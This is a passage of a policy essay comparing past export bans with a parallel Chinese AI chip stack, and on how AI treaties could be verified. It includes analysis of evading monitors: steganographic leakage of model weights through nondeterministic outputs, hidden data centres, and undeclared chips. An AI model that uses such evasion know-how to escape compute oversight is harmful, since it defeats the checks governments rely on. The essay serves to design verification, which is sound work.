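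Under ITAR, the US arms export rules, a single controlled component brings a whole foreign satellite under US export control. Ordinary export rules often exempt foreign products with only a little American content. A French company that used an ITAR-controlled part needed US permission to launch its satellite from China, and the US would not give it.

China could not yet make a satellite that matched Western ones. Its first large export satellite went to Nigeria in 2007 and failed in orbit the next year. The substitute came from France, where Thales Alenia Space and its predecessor Alcatel developed a version of their Spacebus satellite and sold it as "ITAR-free". A Chinese rocket launched one of these satellites, Chinasat-6B, in July 2007, about eight years after the change in the law. Customers outside China, including the European operator Eutelsat, also bought these satellites, partly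 because Chinese launches were cheap.

American satellite makers blamed ITAR for a severe loss of business. Industry groups put the US share of world satellite exports at 73% in 1995 and 25% in 2005. That comparison probably exaggerates the damage. The telecoms crash of 2001 reduced orders everywhere, and European companies were merging into stronger competitors. Buyers worldwide also ordered only around 20 large satellites a year, so a few contracts could change the percentages a lot. But American suppliers did lose some European sales because of export rules meant for China.

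The US also lost the ability to monitor some launches. When it licensed an American satellite for launch in China, Defense Department monitors went along to guard the technology. A satellite with no American parts didn't need a US licence, so no monitors went with it.

The substitute "ITAR-free" satellites turned out to contain some controlled parts from Aeroflex, an American electronics company. In 2013 Aeroflex reached an $8 million settlement with the State Department for exporting controlled parts without the required licences, and Thales Alenia Space stopped offering the satellite line. The restriction did hurt its intended target, since Chinese launch companies had almost no foreign satellites to launch for about six years, from 1999 to 2005.

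A 2012 report by the Defense and State departments concluded that most communications satellites could safely return to the Commerce Department's more flexible rules. Congress allowed this in January 2013 but kept the ban on exports to China, and the change took effect in 2014. The US might have made the same change in 1999, dropping the controls that annoyed its allies while keeping the ones it cared about most.

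### Jet engines, lithography and Russian processors

China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM, a joint venture of America's GE and France's Safran. China began work on a replacement engine, the CJ-1000A, around 2010, and it was still in flight tests in 2025. The blades in the hottest section of an engine work in gas above the melting point of their own metal. Makers keep secret how they cast and coat these blades, and they need thousands of hours of running to find out whether a blade lasts.

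This was only a partial denial, because China lacked the technology to make engines but could buy finished ones. Those sales may even have slowed China's effort to build its own, as Jensen Huang would predict for chips. The US briefly suspended engine exports for the C919 in 2025, in the same weeks as the ban on chip-design software. Military engines are a stricter test, since Western countries stopped selling China arms in 1989. China's WS-10 fighter engine took about two decades to enter service in quantity, and its air force used Russian engines in the meantime.

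Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, is a purer case. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML from shipping any EUV machines to China since 2019. By early 2025, Chinese engineers had built a prototype that could produce EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by the end of that year.

China partly got around the ban. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, used older machines and repeated exposures to make a seven-nanometre processor, which appeared in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023. This method is slower, wastes more chips, and gets harder with each generation. A ban can therefore make a product scarce and expensive even if it doesn't stop production.

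Russia designed its own processors, Elbrus and Baikal, but relied on TSMC to make them. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, tested Elbrus servers in 2021 and judged them unsuitable, citing slow memory and too few cores. TSMC stopped supplying Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia's own factories were then working at around 90 nanometres, several generations behind the 28- and 16-nanometre processes the designs needed.

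The Soviet Union had a similar experience under Western controls that began around 1950. It couldn't legally buy IBM's System/360, but it still wanted the software written for that machine, and largely for that reason it chose in the late 1960s to copy the computer. The first copies arrived in the early 1970s, about seven years after IBM's originals, and Soviet computers never caught up.

### The cases compared

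| Case | What the target already had | Time until a substitute | Quality of the substitute | What the restricting side lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's services for Huawei phones, withheld from 2019 | Open-source Android and an operating system in development | Three months for the first HarmonyOS; over five years for one without Android code | 24% of phone sales in China, few abroad | Its hold over Huawei's phones |
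| Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers, withheld from 2015 | Chinese processor designs and an Intel-based machine | About three years | Roughly 82% of the peak speed of the withheld chip | Public measurements of China's fastest machines |
| Strong encryption, restricted until 2000 | Published algorithms and foreign software companies | None needed | About equal, by one survey | The chance to require key recovery |
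| Satellites with US parts for launch in China, withheld from 1999 | European satellite makers | About eight years | Commercially usable, though some US parts remained | Sales to allies and monitoring of some launches |
| Jet engine technology | State-owned makers and imported engines | Two decades for fighters; over 15 years for airliners | No Chinese engine in C919 service by 2025 | Little |
| EUV lithography, withheld from 2019 | Older lithography machines | None by the end of 2025 | A prototype that had made no working chips | ASML's sales of EUV machines in China |
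| Manufacture of Russian processors, withheld from 2022 | Processor designs but only old factories | Probably many more years | Designs that Russia cannot make at home | Little |

The restricting side lost most where a substitute appeared, as one would expect. It lost least where the target had nowhere else to go.

### What makes a substitute easier to build

Money and a large market help, but they don't separate the successes from the failures. A large market matters because it spreads the cost of development:

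development cost per unit = total development cost ÷ units sold

A $5 billion effort adds $50 to the price of each phone when spread over 100 million phones, but $5,000 to the price of each server when spread over a million servers. This higher cost per unit at low volumes badly hurt Russia's processors, but not China's jet engines and lithography machines, because China is one of the biggest buyers of both and the state has funded them generously for decades.

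Having open or published material to start from made a clearer difference. Huawei began with Android's code and replaced it piece by piece, and programmers abroad began with encryption algorithms that anyone could read. Both substitutes worked from the start, and their makers could sell them while improving them. Turbine blades, by contrast, have no open-source design to start from, and airlines can't use blades that are only 80% as reliable as the originals.

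A programmer can test a change in seconds, while an engine maker may wait months to find out whether one works. Software projects can therefore make many more mistakes in the same number of years.

A country that loses access to a technology may not need to build a replacement if suppliers in other countries can provide one. The satellite controls failed to isolate China completely because France had the skills and a reason to use them. The EUV ban has held because ASML has no competitor and the Netherlands cooperated. The number of countries that must cooperate is probably the best early sign of how long a ban will last, though cooperation can end.

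Finally, buyers have to accept a worse product for a while. NUDT's scientists would rewrite their programs for an unfamiliar processor if their employer told them to. Sberbank was free to choose other processors in 2021 and rejected Elbrus. An embargo can create patient buyers by removing the better product, as the 2022 controls did for Huawei.

### Choosing the cases and explaining them

Histories of export controls mostly cover the bans that produced a famous rival. Suppose governments impose 20 bans, and six lead to a good substitute within ten years. If historians write about five of those six but only three of the other 14, substitutes will appear in five of the eight cases readers see, or 63%, when the true rate is 30%. Industries that lose sales to a ban also pay for studies of foreign competitors, as they did with encryption, but nobody pays for studies of bans that produced no substitute.

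The evidence is also somewhat biased in the other direction, making cutoffs look more effective than they were. A country that hides its successes, as China did with its exascale machines, will look less capable than it is. Some apparent failures may also just be unfinished projects. The CJ-1000A engine may yet power the C919 airliner, in which case the ban will have caused only a long delay.

In nearly every case, plans made before a ban make its effect hard to measure. ShenWei processors dated from 2006, Huawei had a backup for Android before May 2019, and foreign encryption companies already had home customers to serve. The usual before-and-after comparison counts all of their later growth as an effect of the ban. The Tianhe-2 upgrade gives better evidence because NUDT's earlier plan is known, down to the model of chip it meant to buy. Few other targets of export controls have left such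 a clear record of what they would have done without the controls.

### How closely the cases resemble AI software

Huawei's development of HarmonyOS is the closest precedent for replacing CUDA. Huawei kept Android's open layer but had to replace the closed ones, just as a Chinese lab can keep PyTorch but needs substitutes for Nvidia's libraries and drivers. Both platforms also depend on outside developers. But Google's services were already absent from China before the ban, whereas Chinese AI developers used CUDA every day. A phone's operating system also needs only to feel fast, while a kernel that runs at half speed doubles the number of chips a lab must buy. HarmonyOS therefore probably makes CUDA look easier to replace than it is.

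The comparison between supercomputers and AI holds better for hardware than for software. A national laboratory runs a fairly small number of programs, and its staff can spend months adapting each one, whereas most companies that use AI want to download a new model and run it the same afternoon. The TOP500 episode is more relevant to oversight. The ranking depended on voluntary reports, and China's institutes stopped reporting when they began to believe that reports attracted sanctions. A safety regime that relied on labs to declare their training runs would have the same weakness if governments also used the declarations to choose targets for export controls.

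Encryption resembles the open upper layers of the AI stack, where anyone can copy a published method. But it is a poor guide to firmware, because a 1990s encryption program ran on any computer without the chipmaker's signature.

The satellite case is most useful for judging how friendly countries will react. A French company, not a Chinese one, designed out the American parts because the rules applied to its own products. A Malaysian cloud company or a European chip designer could make the same choice about American AI hardware if it could find another supplier. Europe already had a satellite industry in 1999, but it has no equivalent of Nvidia today, so the most likely alternative supplier is Huawei.

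We can learn a good deal about making chips from the histories of jet engines and lithography, but little about writing software. China's AI industry has to do both at once. If the older cases are a guide, it will finish the software before it has enough chips to run it.

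## Would a parallel stack be beyond all oversight?

If Chinese developers moved entirely to Huawei's chips and CANN, the US government would lose most of its remaining influence over their computing, though others might still have some. Ball considers a Chinese chip ecosystem inevitable and thinks that, once it exists, "compute governance as a foreign policy tool is no longer viable". That claim is about American power over other countries and doesn't address whether China's own government could oversee the same chips, or whether the two governments could check on each other.

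### What the US would lose

With a complete Chinese stack, the US and its suppliers would give up:

- reports from the chips on their location, activity and identity
- conditions of sale
- the ability to refuse support, new drivers and the next generation of chips
- the option of adding operating licences later through new firmware

The US had not managed to use most of these options inside China. The more immediate loss would be oversight of the Chinese customers who now rent American chips in other countries.

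### What China's government could see and stop

China's government could get the same cooperation from Huawei that the US government could get from Nvidia. It has already told Chinese companies which chips to buy and which to avoid. It could also order Huawei to report every large customer, or to sign only firmware that requires a licence to run. Local authorities control the land and grid connections that a large data centre needs. If a Chinese lab began a dangerous training run on 50,000 Ascend chips, China's government would be better placed than anyone else to find out and stop it.

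China's current AI rules mostly have other purposes. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) notes that observers often call them "vertical" because they regulate particular uses one at a time, whereas the EU has one broad law. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) reports that requirements to label AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors drove enforcement this year. The internet regulator penalised the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI over labels (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt a company's internal research. A lab could therefore finish a very large training run before those rules applied to the model.

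China's rules are getting closer to covering frontier AI. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the country's first national statute with a section on AI, and it covers risk assessment. In September the regulator published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Mills says extends oversight to AI agents and open-source models. China's Supreme People's Court has also addressed liability. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault, and that developers must take more care as their systems become more autonomous. Liability might make a lab more careful, but a court would hear a case only after the harm had happened.

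The proposal that bears most directly on computing is a set of draft export restrictions. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes how they would also cover chip design and large computing clusters. To apply them, officials would have to list the models and clusters advanced enough to control, and a safety regulator could use the same list.

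China's government may lack the expertise or the will to use this information for safety. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the people in both countries who know most about testing models often lack authority, and the officials with authority lack the capacity to evaluate frontier models. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, argues that China is unlikely to create an independent regulator to enforce computing thresholds, because powerful officials and the companies they support don't want one. China also has no comprehensive AI law yet, only proposals from scholars, including a Nanjing group's draft described in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

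Even a capable Chinese regulator would tell foreigners only what Beijing wanted them to know, and it might have no access to military projects. There are some channels for sharing more, such as the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Zhou Bowen, who heads a new Chinese standards group, has called for countries to explore recognising each other's test results, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*. Mutual recognition would let an American official learn how a Chinese model performed on an agreed test, but not whether the lab had a stronger model it hadn't submitted.

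### What outsiders could learn from code and finished models

Foreign analysts can read much of the Chinese stack's code. From CANN and DeepSeek's published kernels, they can see which chips the software supports, how it divides work among them and how close it comes to the hardware's limits. This helps them estimate how long a training run would take on a given cluster. If an agreement required Huawei to add an operation counter to CANN, anyone could check the published version for it.

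Reading the code would not reveal that a run was taking place. A lab can delete the counter from its own copy, as it could with PyTorch, and the copy sends nothing to the original's publishers.

Outsiders can also test any model that a Chinese lab releases for download. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in July 2026, according to its newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Tests like these could show that a model gives dangerous help with biology, for example, but they come too late to stop its training, and a lab that wanted to hide a model would not release it.

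### How large a data centre has to be before others notice it

Satellites can photograph a data centre whatever chips it contains. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site could be before outsiders lost track of it, and finds that cooling equipment is the most useful sign. A cluster equal to 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large chillers or cooling towers, but fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers stand out beside a building that small, because only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger ones.

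The table also shows how much training each size of cluster could do in 30 days if its chips averaged 40% of an H100's peak speed.

| Cluster (H100 equivalents) | Power | Operations in 30 days | What an observer would see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10²³ | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10²⁴ | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10²⁵ | Cooling equipment that looks too large for the building |
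| 100,000 | 100 MW | 10²⁶ | A major industrial site, difficult to hide |

An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that if a state actively hid a site, nobody could rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents. At the upper end, a secret run could reach 10²⁶ operations in a month. Huawei's slower chips would probably make a cluster somewhat harder to hide, because it would need more chips and more electricity for the same work.

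A photograph of a known data centre doesn't show what the chips inside are doing. Power records help a little, because AI clusters use a lot of power at a steady rate, but outsiders can't get these records without the electricity company's cooperation. Ansari adds that power use alone doesn't show whether a data centre is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

### Counting chips at the factory

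A hidden cluster needs chips, so another approach is to count a country's chips and trace where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Outsiders therefore have a rough total for China but know much less about who controls the chips.

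As China makes more of its own chips, that total will depend increasingly on estimates of factory output:

good chips = wafers × chips per wafer × share that work

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 chips on each. If 30% of the chips work, it has made 180,000 working chips, and if 50% work, it has made 300,000. An analyst who couldn't narrow that range could be off by up to 120,000 chips. If each had half the performance of an H100, that many chips would be enough for a cluster equivalent to 60,000 H100s.

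Foreign suppliers can narrow the estimate. ASML knows how many of its older lithography machines it has sold to Chinese chipmakers, and that number limits how many chips the factories can make with them. Sales of foreign memory and materials give similar clues. This information would not show who bought the finished chips or what was trained on them, and it will become less useful as Chinese suppliers replace foreign ones.

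Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic about tracking new chips, because only a handful of companies make the most advanced ones and a secret factory isn't feasible today. They say that in the worst case, governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. But their analysis leaves out legal and sovereignty problems, and how the US and China would check each other's enforcement. The locations of China's main chip factories are known, but foreign inspectors can't enter them without Beijing's permission.

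### How two countries with different chips could check an agreement

Suppose the US and China agreed that neither would deploy a model trained above some threshold until it had passed a safety test. The American lab uses Nvidia GPUs and the Chinese lab uses Ascends. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking compliance into four tasks. Inspectors must establish that each lab trained its declared models the way it said, that those models meet the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

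The chips could help with the first three tasks by signing records of their work. Huawei, like Nvidia, has built or announced a form of confidential computing that could support this. But American and Chinese inspectors would each have to trust keys and circuits from the other country's company. The two sides could share designs and scan finished chips for hidden changes, but a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues at Oxford found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

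Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate monitoring devices, such as power meters and taps on network cables. Both countries would use the same simple, open-source design. The host country would scan the devices and take apart a random sample to look for spying equipment, and the inspecting country would seal them so that tampering left traces. Ansari thinks this is the right standard, since nuclear inspectors also rely on detecting interference rather than making it impossible. Petrie and colleagues would likewise make FlexHEG open source so that rival states could examine it.

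Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) go further in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* and design a system in which neither side has to trust the other's processors. Their device sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It computes hashes of the data passing through, short fingerprints that would change if the data did, and sends only these to the inspectors. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the same light signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.

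Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator must supply the original data to a secure facility and show that the declared work produces it. If the operator lied about a fraction f of its records and the inspectors check k of them, the chance of catching at least one lie is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre.

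The design has a large remaining gap. AI chips can produce slightly different outputs when they repeat a calculation, and an operator could hide messages in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape this way. For 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is a worst case, with every chip serving users and the operator controlling all the output. The researchers have also not yet tested a complete device, and they assume that guards and physical inspections rule out any other connection to the data centre.

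Inspectors could close much of this gap if they could reproduce the outputs exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports doing so without replacing the software's ordinary kernels, and DeepSeek has published kernels designed to give identical results each time. But exact reproduction normally requires the same kind of chip and the same kernels, so separate stacks make it harder. American inspectors with only Nvidia GPUs could rewrite the Chinese lab's program and look for roughly matching results, but small differences would again be easy to explain away. They could also simulate an Ascend in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes around 10,000 times as much computation as running the real chip, so simulating one second of a single chip's work would take nearly three hours on a similar chip.

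The more practical answer is for China and the US to give each other some of their chips. American inspectors could run Huawei's Ascend chips in an isolated building, with taps on the cables, and wouldn't need to trust the chips. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which the inspecting country secures the computers and the host country controls what leaves the building. China would have to let American inspectors study Huawei's hardware closely, and the US would have to let Chinese inspectors do the same with Nvidia's.

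Power meters avoid the problem of matching software, but they are less precise. If meters and models of the chips' power use could estimate a 200,000-chip data centre's work only to within 5% (an invented figure), an operator could hide the work of 10,000 chips. If the chips were as fast as an H100, that would be 10²⁵ operations a month. Inspectors would also need a separate power model for each kind of chip.

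Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually build several independent ways of checking compliance with an agreement, but warn that, without substantial further research, states or companies could probably get around the technical ones. Ansari similarly finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. A single global stack would make the engineering easier, since inspectors would have one kind of chip to study. But it would still require trust, and China would have even more reason to worry about what an American company had put in the chips.

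### Chips that nobody declared

Good monitoring of declared data centres is of little use if a government can train a forbidden model somewhere else. Baker and colleagues point out that a careful cheater will choose the weakest part of the system. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a violation in a known data centre but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden one, the government would build a hidden one, and the overall chance of catching the violation would be about 40%.

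The best time to solve this problem is before the chips disappear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it unlikely that a verification system could rely on searching for secret data centres, except perhaps for sites with more than 50,000 chips. It puts more emphasis on securing the supply chain. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global chip registry and limits on chip production, though they do not assume that governments are ready to accept them. Owners could still leave some of the chips made before an agreement out of their first declaration.

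*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, addresses this partly by setting low thresholds. Owners could keep large data centres if they accepted monitoring, and the parties could demand inspections of suspicious sites. The draft acknowledges that people with undeclared chips could reach its lowest threshold, where monitoring begins, but says they would probably find it impractical to reach the level at which it bans training. That seems reasonable for a small group, but a government that had kept back tens of thousands of chips would find it much easier.

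People may be harder to hide than chips. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, as Baker and colleagues note. If each of n insiders independently reports a violation with probability r, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 287 people each have a 1% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 94%. But a state could choose 50 loyal people and watch them closely. If each then had a 0.2% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one would is only about 10%. Fewer people will also need to know as AI systems do more of the research.

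Researchers have begun to study this more systematically. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms and ranks those for covert projects separately, though its rankings are informal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide a cluster under the sea and whether heat, sound or images would reveal it. According to the paper, nobody had seriously studied this before. The state might also have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such projects, so more people could disclose the secret.

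### Other countries that buy Huawei's systems

An agreement between the US and China would have another gap if other countries ran large clusters of Huawei chips. A Chinese lab could rent them, or the host country could train a dangerous model of its own.

Public evidence from 2025 shows Huawei's search for foreign buyers more clearly than any deliveries. In May, Malaysian deputy minister Teo Nie Ching said the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend units by 2026, but her office soon withdrew the statement. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered small numbers of the older Ascend 910B to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not completed a deal. Both accounts predate the Ascend 950, so they don't show how much Huawei has exported since. Limited production and strong demand in China leave it fewer chips to sell abroad.

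The US has some legal influence even over these chips. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Ascend 910 chips could violate American export rules, because it presumed that Huawei had designed or made them with American technology. A bank or cloud company that does business in the US would take that warning seriously. The warning would matter less to a government that had chosen Huawei to avoid American pressure. The legal argument would also weaken if Huawei removed the remaining American technology.

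Huawei and Beijing would gain the influence that Nvidia and Washington lost. Huawei could collect readings from the systems it services abroad and withhold new firmware from a customer. If China adopts its proposed controls on exporting large clusters, officials could also attach conditions to each sale, whether for safety or to win support in a trade dispute, as the US has done with its own technology. The host government could send its own inspectors into the building, and neither supplier could easily prevent it. A workable agreement would therefore need host countries as members, and might have to offer them access to chips or models in return.

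### The danger of a single global stack

A world in which everyone depended on Nvidia would be easier to monitor, but other countries would have few ways to hold the monitors to account. If an American decision cut off a company in Kenya or Indonesia, the company couldn't vote out the government that made it, and without a second supplier it couldn't buy elsewhere.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) assesses a more extreme version, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and takes unilateral control of AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war, of losing control of AI and of locking in a bad political order as high, and only the danger of misuse by others as low. These ratings are their own judgments, and such a project would involve far more than a monopoly on chips. But although they are among the people most worried about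 AI causing human extinction, they would still rather have an internationally agreed ability to halt development than American control.

Relying on one company also means that a single mistake can affect everyone. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. A similar flaw in the only widely used AI chip could expose labs in every country or disable the monitoring in all of them. Attackers could also exploit the monitoring itself, as Nvidia has warned they could with built-in access. Ball points to Chinese hackers who entered American telephone networks partly through systems legally required for police wiretaps.

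A second stack would limit that damage and give buyers an alternative. It wouldn't make either supplier accountable, since a country that left Nvidia for Huawei would depend on Beijing instead of Washington. One government would also find it harder to stop a dangerous training run in another country, which matters a great deal if that government is right about the danger.

Some of the concentration of power comes from letting the same overseer both monitor chips and switch them off, and these abilities can be separated. Baker and colleagues describe a version of operating licences in which a country's own chips approve the licences for its data centres, while foreign inspectors monitor the messages to and from those chips. The inspectors would know how many chips the country had licensed, but they couldn't shut any of them down. The US and China could each accept this arrangement without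 giving the other an off-switch, and they wouldn't need to use the same chips.
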